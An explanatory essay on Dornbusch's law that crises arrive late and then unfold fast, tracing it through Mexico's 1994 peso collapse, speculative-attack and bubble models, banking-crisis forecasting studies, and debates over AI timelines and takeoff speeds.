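# Dornbusch's law: crises arrive later than expected, then unfold faster than expected

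## What did Dornbusch say, and about which crisis?

Dornbusch's law is the saying that a crisis takes longer to arrive than people expect and then happens faster than they expect. It is an unproven rule of thumb that the economist Rudiger (Rudi) Dornbusch (1942–2002) offered while talking about Mexico in an interview. Mexico's currency had collapsed in the last days of 1994. Dornbusch was a German-born professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on exchange rates and on how Latin American governments bring down inflation. His saying makes one claim about when a crisis begins (the late half) and another about how quickly it then unfolds (the fast half), and either can be false while the other is true.

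### Pegs, reserves and an expensive peso

A currency peg is a government's promise to hold its currency at or near a fixed price in another currency, often the dollar. When people want to sell more pesos than others will buy at the promised price, the central bank buys the surplus with its reserves, the foreign money it holds for this purpose. It can also raise interest rates to give people a reason to keep their pesos. It cannot print dollars, so a peg under steady selling pressure lasts only until the reserves run out and nobody will lend more. If the government then sets a new, lower price, that is a devaluation. If it stops promising any price, the currency floats.

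Problems can build up under a currency peg long before anyone attacks it. Suppose a dollar buys three pesos all year while Mexican prices rise by 20 percent and American prices by 3. Mexican goods now cost a fifth more in dollars, and American goods have become cheaper relative to Mexican ones. Economists call this a real appreciation. It becomes an overvaluation when it goes further than the country's productivity and prospects justify. Exports then struggle, imports rise, and the country runs a deficit on its current account (trade, plus interest and similar payments), which foreigners have to finance by lending or investing. But nobody can observe the "right" price of a currency, and a finance minister can always reply that the peso is expensive because the economy has improved.

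### Mexico, 1987 to 1994

In December 1987, with prices more than doubling every year, the Mexican government made a pact with unions and employers. They would restrain wages and prices, and the government would slow the peso's fall against the dollar, which kept imports cheap and brought inflation down. According to Dornbusch and Werner (1994), in *Mexico*, consumer-price inflation fell from 132 percent in 1987 to about 10 percent in 1993. But prices kept rising faster than the peso fell. In 1991 they rose by almost 23 percent while the dollar rose only 6 percent against the peso, and from then on the government held the peso roughly constant. Dornbusch, Goldfajn and Valdes (1995), in *Currency Crises and Collapses*, calculated that between 1988 and 1993 wholesale prices measured in dollars rose by 55.5 percent in Mexico and 11.1 percent in the United States, which made Mexico about 40 percent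 more expensive relative to the United States.

Imports more than tripled between 1985 and 1992, while exports grew by about three-quarters. The current-account deficit rose from $14.6 billion in 1991 to $28.8 billion in 1994 (Espinosa and Russell, 1996). Foreign money easily covered the gap for years. But $21.1 billion of the $26.5 billion that came in during 1992 went into shares and bonds, which their owners could sell quickly.

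In 1991 Dornbusch recommended fixing the peso to the dollar permanently, and in February 1992 he still saw no problem in doing so, provided inflation dropped rapidly to American levels. It did not drop that far, and by early 1993 he was advising Mexico to let the peso slide by about 22 percent a year at first and accept some inflation. That year he took his case to President Carlos Salinas, whom he had advised. He showed Salinas diagrams of Chile, which had fixed its own peso in 1979 to break inflation and then run up an enormous external deficit. Chile devalued in June 1982, and its output per head fell by more than 15 percent that year. By Dornbusch's later account, Salinas understood the parallel, and Dornbusch left expecting Mexico to devalue after the summer, but it did not. Dornbusch had misjudged the timing himself, although his mistake was about what a politician would choose to do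 rather than how long investors would wait.

The paper with his MIT colleague Alejandro Werner followed in the spring of 1994. It called for a devaluation of 20 percent, which the two economists estimated would bring the trade deficit to about zero. They wrote that overvaluation ends in great damage, and that in Mexico "that sad ending lies ahead unless the currency is devalued." They described how growth would slow, then interest rates would rise to defend the currency, then firms and later banks would weaken, and finally speculators would move in, but they gave no date. They also quoted the reply of Guillermo Ortiz, the deputy finance minister, that a stronger peso was a natural consequence of reform. By that August, Ortiz was the main advocate of devaluation inside the government, according to *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter in the International Monetary Fund's official history.

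By then politics had begun to frighten investors. An armed uprising broke out in the southern state of Chiapas in January 1994. On 23 March an assassin killed Luis Donaldo Colosio, the ruling party's candidate for president, and the central bank began losing reserves rapidly. To keep lenders from leaving, the government replaced ordinary peso treasury bills with tesobonos, short-term bills payable in pesos but tied to the value of the dollar. Tesobonos protected their holders from a devaluation, so investors accepted a much lower interest rate. Their share of the government's outstanding bills rose from 6 percent at the end of February to 50 percent at the end of November. The switch gave the government more time, but it also meant that any devaluation would immediately raise its debt in pesos.

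The government had chances to act earlier. Markets were calm after Ernesto Zedillo won the presidential election in August, but the finance minister, Pedro Aspe, and the head of the central bank preferred to wait. A second political murder followed in September. In mid-November, money left the country faster as American interest rates rose, and on the weekend of the 19th and 20th Zedillo and the outgoing president, Salinas, met with their advisers at Salinas's home. Zedillo now thought devaluation was inevitable and Salinas was ready to take the blame, but Aspe talked them out of it.

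The peso collapsed in three days. On Monday 19 December, with a dollar at 3.46 pesos, the Chiapas rebels seized several towns and share prices fell sharply. That evening the new finance minister asked union and business leaders to let the peso float. They refused and settled on a 15 percent devaluation, which took effect the next morning. Investors thought it was too little and kept selling. By Wednesday afternoon the government had given up defending the peso, and on Thursday a dollar cost 4.8 pesos. By 6 January the peso had lost 40 percent of its value, the central bank's net reserves were close to zero, and Mexico was asking the IMF for help with $40 billion to $50 billion of foreign debt that would soon fall due.

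Even close observers had little warning. On 30 November, members of the IMF's board had cited Mexico as a model candidate for a new kind of loan meant for well-run countries. At 11 p.m. on 19 December, Stanley Fischer, the Fund's second-in-command, was discussing the Middle East by phone with an American Treasury official, who mentioned in passing that Mexico would devalue the next day. The Fund had no current figure for Mexico's reserves, and the latest published figure, for mid-October, showed no significant worsening since April.

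### The interview

The saying comes from an interview Dornbusch gave to Frontline, a documentary series on the American public broadcaster PBS. The transcript is online as Frontline's *Dr. Rudi Dornbusch*. Dornbusch had been insisting that Mexico's crash was predictable, and the interviewer asked why Wall Street had not seen it coming. He answered that an overvalued currency "isn't tantamount to a crisis." A crisis, he said, "takes a much longer time coming than you think", and then "happens much faster than you would have thought". He said this was exactly what happened in Mexico: "It took forever and then it took a night."

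People who quote Dornbusch usually leave out what he said next. To say that a collapse will happen "is not enough", because "you really have to know when". Investors were comfortable not knowing, because they believed they could get out quickly and were earning good money in the meantime. Someone who sold all their Mexican shares at the start of 1993, when Dornbusch began urging a faster slide in the peso, would indeed have missed a rise of almost 50 percent that year. He was explaining why well-informed people stay in a position that they have reason to think is doomed. He was also conceding that his own forecast, though right about the direction, didn't include a date.

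Mexico's crisis came late if the clock starts with Dornbusch's change of mind, nearly two years before the collapse. Whether it then unfolded fast depends on what one measures. The government abandoned its policy within days, and the central bank lost $6.4 billion in a single week. But reserves fell by $18.9 billion over the whole of 1994, and a good part of that had gone by April, though few people could see the decline. The economist J. Bradford De Long summarized Edwards and Savastano's argument in *The Mexican Peso in the Aftermath of the 1994 Currency Crisis* as saying that most of the available information in 1993 and 1994 suggested that matters were getting out of hand, and that what most analysts missed was how big the problem was.

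Francisco Gil-Díaz, a former deputy head of Mexico's central bank, disputes Dornbusch's diagnosis. In *The Origin of Mexico's 1994 Financial Crisis* (1998), he denies that overvaluation had anything to do with the crisis. He blames a lending binge by badly supervised and thinly capitalised banks, whose credit to the private sector grew by 277 percent in real terms between the end of 1988 and November 1994. If he is right, the crash Dornbusch foresaw happened for a different reason than the one Dornbusch gave, and it is less clear what was "late". But Gil-Díaz also thinks the near-fixed exchange rate had become steadily harder to sustain, and he repeats another economist's description of the collapse as a death foretold that still came as a surprise.

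Dornbusch made the remark in an interview for Frontline's *Murder, Money, & Mexico*, which aired on 8 April 1997. Some later accounts date it to 1995, but in the transcript he looks back on Mexico's recovery from the slump of that year, mentions the Russian billionaires who paid for Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and jokes about President Clinton's use of the Lincoln Bedroom to reward donors, which was in the news in the winter of 1996–97. He also offers Thailand, which gave up its peg in July 1997, as an example of a country that refuses to devalue for fear of doing "a Mexico". Dornbusch and colleagues had expressed the same idea in different words in a 1995 paper, which may be how the earlier date became attached to the quotation. They wrote that an overvalued currency becomes unsustainable without causing an immediate crisis, and that in the worst cases the whole strategy then "unraveled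 in almost no time".

### From "the crisis" to "things"

The best-known version is worded differently and owes much to Lawrence Summers, an American economist who was the Treasury official in charge of international affairs when the peso fell. In *The world must insist that Europe act*, a newspaper column about the eurozone's debt troubles, Summers (2011) credited Dornbusch with a dictum about economics, that "things take longer to happen than you think they will" but then move more quickly than had seemed possible. This version refers to "things" rather than a crisis, but the change hardly mattered in 2011 because Summers was writing about a currency system under growing strain, the sort of case Dornbusch had in mind.

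By the end of 2023, Summers was also applying the sentence to technology. A month after joining the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, he told Harvard Kennedy School alumni on a conference call that it was "a general lesson about technologies", without naming Dornbusch. His examples were electricity, which took a very long time to raise productivity, and the Kindle, which seemed to be going nowhere for years until many people stopped reading paper newspapers. In March 2024 he called it the right general rule for technological innovation, as Daniel (2024), in *Larry Summers, now an OpenAI board member, thinks AI could replace…*, reported from a conference in Hong Kong. Summers expected no "productivity miracle" from AI within three to five years, but thought it might replace almost all forms of human labour over a generation.

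Dornbusch's law loses much of its support when it is applied to the adoption of technology instead of to crises. Dornbusch could speak of "the crisis" because Mexico's deficit needed new foreign money every year and its reserves were finite. That could not continue, so the main open question was when it would end. A late technology, by contrast, may be about to arrive or may never work, and anyone who uses the rule as a forecast has already assumed the first. Examples such as the Kindle and electricity are inventions that succeeded, and the list leaves out those that never arrived.

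Applying the law to the Kindle also loses the link between the delay and the speed that follows. In Mexico the delay did damage because the government maintained the peg by swapping peso debt for dollar-linked debt, which is a large part of why the fall was so violent. Dornbusch told Frontline that even a messy devaluation in 1993 would have been far less messy than what came. Nothing comparable happened with the Kindle, and e-reader buyers don't race one another for a limited stock of dollars, as peso holders did that December. Slow years can prepare a rapid spread if firms use them to invest and learn, and Summers meant something like this by a "productivity J curve". But that is a different mechanism and needs its own evidence.

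On both occasions Summers also brought up self-driving cars. In 2023 he said they had been two years away for the last ten years. A few months later he added that huge numbers of people had worked on them for years, without a single driver losing a job and without any output that showed up in the statistics. The point about output is now out of date, because Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, sells rides to the public in several American cities. The company reports, based on its own safety analyses, that its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. The existence of the service does not show whether taxi drivers have lost work as a result.

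Self-driving cars fit the first half of Dornbusch's law well, since they arrived later than expected. They fit the second half, about fast unfolding, only loosely, since the service has spread city by city over years, and that growth can be reversed. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise then paused its driverless rides across the country. Mexico's authorities had no comparable way to halt the crisis in December 1994. They let short-term interest rates rise from 15 to 32 percent, but the country kept losing reserves.

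## Why would a crisis come late and then happen fast, and how often does it?

Economists explain why crises unfold fast better than why they arrive late. Their standard explanation for the speed is a model of the speculative attack, a sudden rush to exchange a pegged currency for reserves before the peg breaks. But the crisis comes early in this model, which fits poorly with the claim in Dornbusch's law that crises arrive later than expected.

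### Why the last reserves go at once

The American economist Paul Krugman built the first version in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises* (1979). He noted that in a typical crisis, reserves shrink gradually until a sudden attack takes what is left, generally well before they would have run out. Robert Flood and Peter Garber published a simpler version in 1984, which Krugman (1999), in *Balance Sheets, the Transfer Problem, and Financial Crises*, called "much cleaner" than his own. Flood and Kramer (1996) explain that simpler version step by step in *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994*.

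A government runs a budget deficit, and its central bank creates money to cover it. While the peg holds, people want to keep only a certain amount of the currency, so they exchange the extra money for dollars at the central bank. Reserves therefore fall each year by the amount of new money. If the bank starts with reserves R and loses m a year, they should last R/m years.

Speculators can do that sum too. They know that once the peg is gone, the continuing money creation will push the currency steadily down, and that people will then want to hold less of it. Anyone who means to cut their holdings would rather do so while the central bank is still selling dollars at the old price. The attack comes at

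T = R/m − k

where k stands for how strongly people cut their holdings once depreciation begins. It is measured in years. If k is 1.5, each percentage point of yearly depreciation makes people want to hold 1.5 percent less of the currency.

Suppose a central bank has $30 billion of reserves and loses $5 billion a year, and k is 1.5 years. At that rate the reserves would last six years, but the attack comes after four and a half. By then the bank has lost $22.5 billion, and speculators buy the remaining $7.5 billion at once. That amount matches the fall in demand for the currency when the peg breaks. If the public holds $50 billion worth of the currency, another $5 billion of new money a year then raises the price of the dollar by 10 percent a year, at least at first. With k at 1.5 years, people want to hold 15 percent less of the currency, which is $7.5 billion.

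Competition among the speculators determines the date of the attack. If they attacked in year 3, they would hand in $15 billion of the currency, leaving so little in circulation that a dollar would cost 15 percent less than they had just paid for it. If they all waited until year 5, the dollar would jump by 5 percent at the moment of collapse, and anyone who had bought a little sooner would make an instant profit. Each speculator would therefore try to buy a little earlier, until there was no jump left to profit from.

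This explains the speed. But a finance minister who predicted the date by dividing reserves by the rate of loss would see the crisis arrive 18 months early, the opposite of what Dornbusch described. The crisis also doesn't surprise the speculators in the model, since they all know the date.

Real collapses are messier than the model. In the model, the dollar does not jump when the peg breaks, but in Mexico it rose by almost 40 percent between Monday and Thursday, so many holders of pesos had not seen the collapse coming. The model also assumes that the money supply shrinks as people exchange their currency for dollars. Writing with Mexico in mind, Flood, Garber and Kramer (1995) called that assumption "grossly at odds with actual experience" in *Collapsing Exchange Rate Regimes*, because central banks usually put the money back into circulation.

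Some attacks also fail. In May 1994 speculators attacked the Greek drachma, and the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves, in a single week. It then raised its overnight penalty rate to 185 percent, which made it ruinously expensive to borrow drachmas and sell them, as speculators did to bet against the currency. By mid-June the drachma had more than recovered against the dollar, as Flood and Kramer recount. Mexico let its short-term rates rise only to 32 percent that December. A government whose banks are already full of bad loans is less able to do what Greece did, because very high rates bankrupt borrowers and the banks that lent to them.

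Budget deficits do not explain the speed of the Asian crisis of 1997. Krugman (1998), in *What Happened to Asia?*, pointed out that the governments concerned had roughly balanced budgets and low inflation. Many economists came to put more weight on private debt. Krugman's *Crises* (2000) sketches a version in which firms have borrowed in dollars. When money leaves the country, the currency falls and the firms' debts grow in local currency. Some firms fail, which scares investors into withdrawing more money, and the currency falls again. Between 1996 and 1998, the Asian crisis countries as a group went from a current-account deficit of 5 percent of GDP to a surplus of 9 percent.

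Dornbusch (2002), in *A Primer on Emerging-Market Crises*, distinguished the new, fast kind of currency crisis from "slow-motion" crises in countries where the government tightly controls finance. In those countries, overspending ends in a long-expected devaluation and the finance minister loses his job, but little else happens. He cited Egypt as a country where this was still the case. So the part of the law about speed applies mainly to countries with open financial markets and large debts that lenders can call in quickly.

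### Why it takes so long

Dornbusch argued that crises come late because a country or banking system with a hole in its accounts can in principle carry on "almost forever" as long as new money covers the hole and outsiders cannot see it clearly. Elections also delay crises, because creditors assume that a government will do anything to avoid one before the vote, including raising interest rates and issuing dollar-linked debt like Mexico's tesobonos. Dornbusch thought this was why crises happen after elections.

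The crisis begins when foreign lenders stop lending. Dornbusch quoted a bankers' adage, "it's not speed that kills, but the sudden stop", and economists still call such an episode a sudden stop. A country that has been borrowing 5 percent of its income from abroad each year must immediately find that money somewhere else. The timing depends on lenders' confidence, which something quite small can upset. Dornbusch said Turkey had "forever been on the short list" for a crisis. In late 2000 the Romanian subsidiary of a bad Turkish bank failed, and within days Turkey faced the collapse of its currency.

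Why don't lenders who can see the trouble leave sooner? Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, worked out an answer for the stock market. In their model, share prices start to rise above what the companies are worth at some unknown moment. Professional traders notice this one after another, but none knows whether they were among the first or the last. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold or, failing that, when it reaches a certain size.

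Traders have to weigh the gains they would miss by selling early against losing all their gains by selling late. Suppose shares earn 2 percent a month more than a safe deposit, and a crash would cost 30 percent. Then it pays to stay invested as long as the chance of a crash in the coming month is below about 6 percent. So each trader waits for a while after noticing the bubble. If they notice it at sufficiently different times, there are never enough sellers to burst it, and it grows to its full size even though every professional knows about it.

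A bubble can last because traders do not know when it began, and so do not know its last possible day. The usual argument that it cannot last would hold only if they did know, because everyone would then sell the day before, and therefore the day before that, and so on back to the present. Public news lets traders sell together, which they could not arrange among themselves, because they all see it at the same moment. Even a minor event, such as the failure of a Romanian bank, can therefore set off a disproportionately large crash.

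Abreu and Brunnermeier cite Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund. He held internet shares in early 2000 although he knew technology stocks were overvalued, and he resigned that April. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. Staying out was no safer for a fund manager's career. Julian Robertson refused to buy technology shares for his Tiger fund and had to close it because its returns could not keep up.

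The theory applies fairly well to currencies, since people who hold an overvalued currency often earn high interest while they wait, and the idea of a critical mass of sellers came from work on currency attacks. It explains why a doomed situation can last, but not why people would misjudge how long, because the traders in the model judge the odds correctly.

### Late without a mistake

A crisis can feel late even to a forecaster who gave exactly the right odds. Suppose that a fragile country has a 5 percent chance of a crisis each month until it has one. If this chance, called the hazard rate, stays at 5 percent, half of all such crises come within about 13.5 months, and 29 percent take more than two years.

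With a steady hazard rate, quiet years do not bring the crisis any closer. The average wait is 20 months at the start and still 20 months after two uneventful years. About a quarter of the crises arrive within six months, but people don't coin sayings about those because they make the forecaster look good.

A steady hazard rate is a simplification, but a reasonable one when a crisis depends on a chance trigger. In some models a crisis has no due date, so it makes little sense to call it late. Maurice Obstfeld showed in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* that investors can force the collapse of a peg that could otherwise have lasted indefinitely, if enough of them come to expect it to collapse.

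Taken literally, Dornbusch's law is the stronger claim that people predict crises too early on average. A forecaster whose predicted crises have tended to arrive a year late could correct for this by adding a year to new predictions. Forecasters are well calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, and for them crises come before the middle estimate about as often as after it. So the literal law can stay true only for people who don't correct their dates.

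Crises could seem to come later than expected even if economists' forecasts were right on average, because the public hears the early forecasts first. Suppose a hundred economists' guesses are scattered evenly around the right date. The first to warn the public will mostly be those who guessed too early, and by the time the crisis comes, they will have been publicly wrong the longest.

There is better evidence of a real forecasting error in the claim that crises unfold faster than expected. A year or two before Thailand's crash, Krugman warned that Southeast Asia was running deficits as large as Latin America's had been in 1994. But even the pessimists badly underestimated the damage. Krugman later admitted that they, himself included, had expected an ordinary currency crisis and at most a modest downturn.

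### Crises that did not come

In *Dornbusch's Law And The Euro*, Krugman (2012) later applied the law to a crisis that had not happened yet. He wrote on 20 July 2012, when a rescue for Spain had just disappointed investors, that it was hard to say when the full-blown crisis would start. Markets seemed to expect the worst, but not right away, which looked to him like Dornbusch's law in action.

The following week Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said the bank was ready to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and interest rates on Spanish bonds fell sharply. Krugman (2012), in *Crash of the Bumblebee*, still thought it very much in doubt that the euro would be saved, but no country has left it. Unlike Mexico's central bank, which could not create dollars, the European Central Bank can create as many euros as it likes. Once Draghi made clear he was willing to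 use that power, speculators had no dwindling stock of reserves to race for.

Krugman's syndicated column *Expecting the Worst*, which reprinted the euro passage, also mocked people who kept expecting American deficits to cause a debt crisis and "Zimbabwe-style inflation" despite years of low interest rates. They too could have quoted Dornbusch in their defense. When American inflation reached 9 percent in 2022, a decade later and after a pandemic, anyone could have called it the predicted inflation arriving late.

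Economists have been warning of a dollar crash for even longer. In the mid-2000s several, including Krugman, warned that America's large external deficit could end in a sudden fall of the dollar. The crisis of 2008 began in mortgage lending instead, and the dollar rose as frightened investors bought American government bonds. In April 2025 the dollar fell while long-term interest rates rose, a combination more typical of troubled emerging markets. In *A Financial Crisis Primer, Part I*, Krugman (2025) wondered whether these were the early stages of an American financial crisis, but none followed that year.

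Predicted crises that never come rarely get into the evidence for Dornbusch's law, because people start with crises that happened, such as Mexico's, and look back to see who predicted them and when. If the forecaster set no deadline, a crisis that hasn't come need not count as a failed prediction, since it may just be late.

In his *Primer*, Dornbusch proposed that countries with good balance sheets do not have crises. He conceded that the rule risked being circular, since people might judge the balance sheets by whether a crisis came. One of his examples was Argentina, whose sound banks had helped it through other countries' troubles. The conference volume with his paper came out in January 2002, the same month Argentina gave up its peg to the dollar. The country had already frozen its citizens' bank deposits and stopped paying its foreign debts.

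### Counting the warnings

A fair test starts with the warnings and counts what followed, including false alarms. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues did this in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022) for banking crises in 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They defined a crisis as either a bank panic or a fall of more than 30 percent in bank shares together with widespread bank failures. They put a country in the "red zone" if, over the past three years, growth in its business debt relative to the economy ranked in the top fifth of all cases in their data and growth in its share prices ranked in the top third. A second version of the rule used household debt and house prices.

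In normal times the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7 percent. It was 45 percent in the business red zone and 37 percent in the household red zone. The chance of a crisis within one year was only 13 or 14 percent in either red zone, and the economists concluded that crises are often slow to develop even after the warning signs appear. Crises that followed the business signal began an average of 2.9 years after it first appeared. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007.

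Greenwood and colleagues calculated the cutoffs from data for the whole period, so the rule benefited somewhat from hindsight. When they recalculated the cutoffs using only data available at the time, the results were somewhat weaker but similar.

So the study gives some support to the late half of the law, because the danger is visible years ahead and a crisis usually does not come in the first year. But it cannot show that crises come later than people expect, because it did not record what anyone expected at the time. It also did not measure how quickly a crisis unfolds once it has begun. The warnings were often wrong. Countries were in the business red zone 75 times, counting each year separately, and no crisis followed within three years in 41 of those cases. The signals also missed 18 of the 50 crises in the data, which came without either kind of red zone in the three years before.

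In the same figures, a warning that had gone three years without a crisis was more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of a delayed crisis. Of the 75 business signals, 10 were followed by a crisis within one year, 20 within two, 34 within three and 36 within four. Only 2 of the 41 signals that had gone three years without a crisis were therefore followed by one in the fourth year. That is about 5 percent, close to the 4 percent risk that an average country runs in any year. These counts are small, and they overlap because a country often stayed in the red zone for several years running.

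## Has AI progress come late and then fast?

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, opened an essay with Dornbusch's saying, in the wording about "things" that Summers had used (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). The essay was about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can. Patel later defined it in a more testable way, as AI that could completely automate 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs.

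Applied to AI, the fast half of the law is about the takeoff, a word with two meanings. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the classic meaning is the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. Other people mean the period in which AI begins to transform the economy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would rather measure changes in the physical world. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace, in fields such as batteries and robotics, would fit into one calendar year. She suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect AGI very soon but a slow transformation afterwards, which is the reverse of Dornbusch's law.

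### A missing ability

Patel expected a delay because AI models lack continual learning, the ability to learn on the job. A model can pick up a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and leaving written notes for the next one. He had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast and still paid a person to tidy the transcripts. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

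He expected a "huge discontinuity" in the value of the models once they could learn this way, because copies of a model could pool what they learned. One AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. Two researchers at the AI company Anthropic had told him to expect agents that could do a person's taxes by the end of 2026.

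Patel's argument connects the delay to the later speed better than Summers's Kindle example does, because computing power keeps growing during the wait. In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train a single model, roughly 3,000 times more. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person from that much computation would immediately be far beyond human ability. Greenblatt thought this unlikely, and expected AI to learn less efficiently than people for some time and to make up for it with more data and computation.

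Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that anyone for whom the saying is true must be "poorly calibrated". But he expected AI progress to feel the way the saying describes, because either the technology or its adoption would grow exponentially. He was inclined to bet on earlier dates than Patel's for both milestones.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, accepted most of Patel's reasoning but not the 2032 date. In his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he gave even odds that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028. He argued that AI would by then be good enough at programming to speed up AI research, so an advance that seemed due in 2032 would come later in 2028. His argument resembles Dornbusch's law, although he did not mention Dornbusch.

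By December Patel still expected the change to come late, but he now expected it to unfold more gradually. He had predicted in June that a broken early version of continual learning would come first and give plenty of notice. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he added that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years after that. He also expected competitors to quickly copy the first company to make progress, and the millionth copy of an AI consultant to learn little that the others had not. He therefore no longer expected runaway gains for whoever got there first.

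Neither of Patel's dates has come yet. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong tested six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. The tasks did not include tax returns, but the result suggests that AI still struggles with some ordinary office work. In late November, Patel still argued in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

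Yet he had just shortened his overall forecast considerably. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he predicted it would arrive by 2030 and thought it could come as early as 2027. His new reason, which Kokotajlo had already given, was that AI would automate AI research. Eleven months earlier, Patel had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI.

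### Steady growth that looks sudden

An economy can seem to take off even if AI grows at the same rate every year. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1 percent of output and triples each year, while everything else grows by 3 percent.

| Year | AI's share of output at year's end | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 5% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 8% |
| 5 | 17% | 16% |
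| 6 | 38% | 37% |

For three years the effect is small enough to mistake for an ordinary boom. A forecaster could correctly predict that AI will make up 38 percent of the economy after six years, but expect the share to rise by the same amount each year. By the end of year three, this forecaster expects 19 percent and sees 2.4 percent, so AI looks badly late. Then more than half of the whole rise comes in the final year. Both halves of Dornbusch's law would seem true to this forecaster, whose only mistake was to assume a steady rise.

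The example cannot run much longer, because in a seventh year of tripling, total output would grow by 78 percent. It also assumes that AI's output adds to the rest of the economy and replaces none of it. The tripling is not guaranteed either, and a new industry that stops growing once it reaches 1 percent of total output never produces a takeoff.

### When AI does AI research

AI research could speed up much more sharply if AI does a growing part of it. Suppose the next generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the one before. The following generations take 8 months, 5.3 months, 3.6 months and so on, and the total stays under three years however many generations there are. But research also gets harder as the easy ideas run out. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the two effects cancel out and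 every generation takes 12 months.

AI cannot speed up some parts of research. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips, an AI that did everything else instantly would only double the pace. More chips would help, but companies have to build factories to make them and power plants to run them.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 looking for evidence of such an acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup at Anthropic. METR's *Independent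 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check that judgment.

Doubling the pace is not yet a takeoff in either sense, because progress could continue at the new speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) found that if the acceleration instead compounds, with each gain producing the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

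*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects that forecast. Tadepalli points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, while many sceptics think the bottleneck comes afterwards, when AI has to learn work for which data is hard to collect, so the METR report gives them no reason to change their minds. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speedup without any feedback from AI. *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026) similarly predicts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research within a few years. Lambert thinks this will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the models very different in kind.

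Forecasters on both sides of the debate over AI timelines now take a fast takeoff seriously. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, still sees about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

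A long delay could also mean that AGI is further away than people thought. In his June 2025 essay, Patel noted that companies had been increasing the computing power used to train their best models more than fourfold a year, and argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent this from continuing beyond 2030. After that, he expected the chance of AGI in any given year (the hazard rate, in the terms used for currency crises) to fall steeply. If he was right, someone still waiting for AGI in 2032 should expect a longer wait, whereas a believer in Dornbusch's law might expect it at any moment.

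### Small gains, sudden jumps

Small improvements in reliability can make an AI suddenly useful. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes the task 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Someone who tested single steps would see a good AI get slightly better, while a customer would see a useless product become reliable. An AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes succeeds more often than this, and real mistakes tend to cluster in the hardest steps.

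In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer to a sum counts only when every digit is right, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply as models get larger. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for each correct digit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

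The reply shows that forecasters might see a jump coming if they measure the right thing. The jump is still real for users, because a tax return with 95 percent of its entries right may have to be redone.

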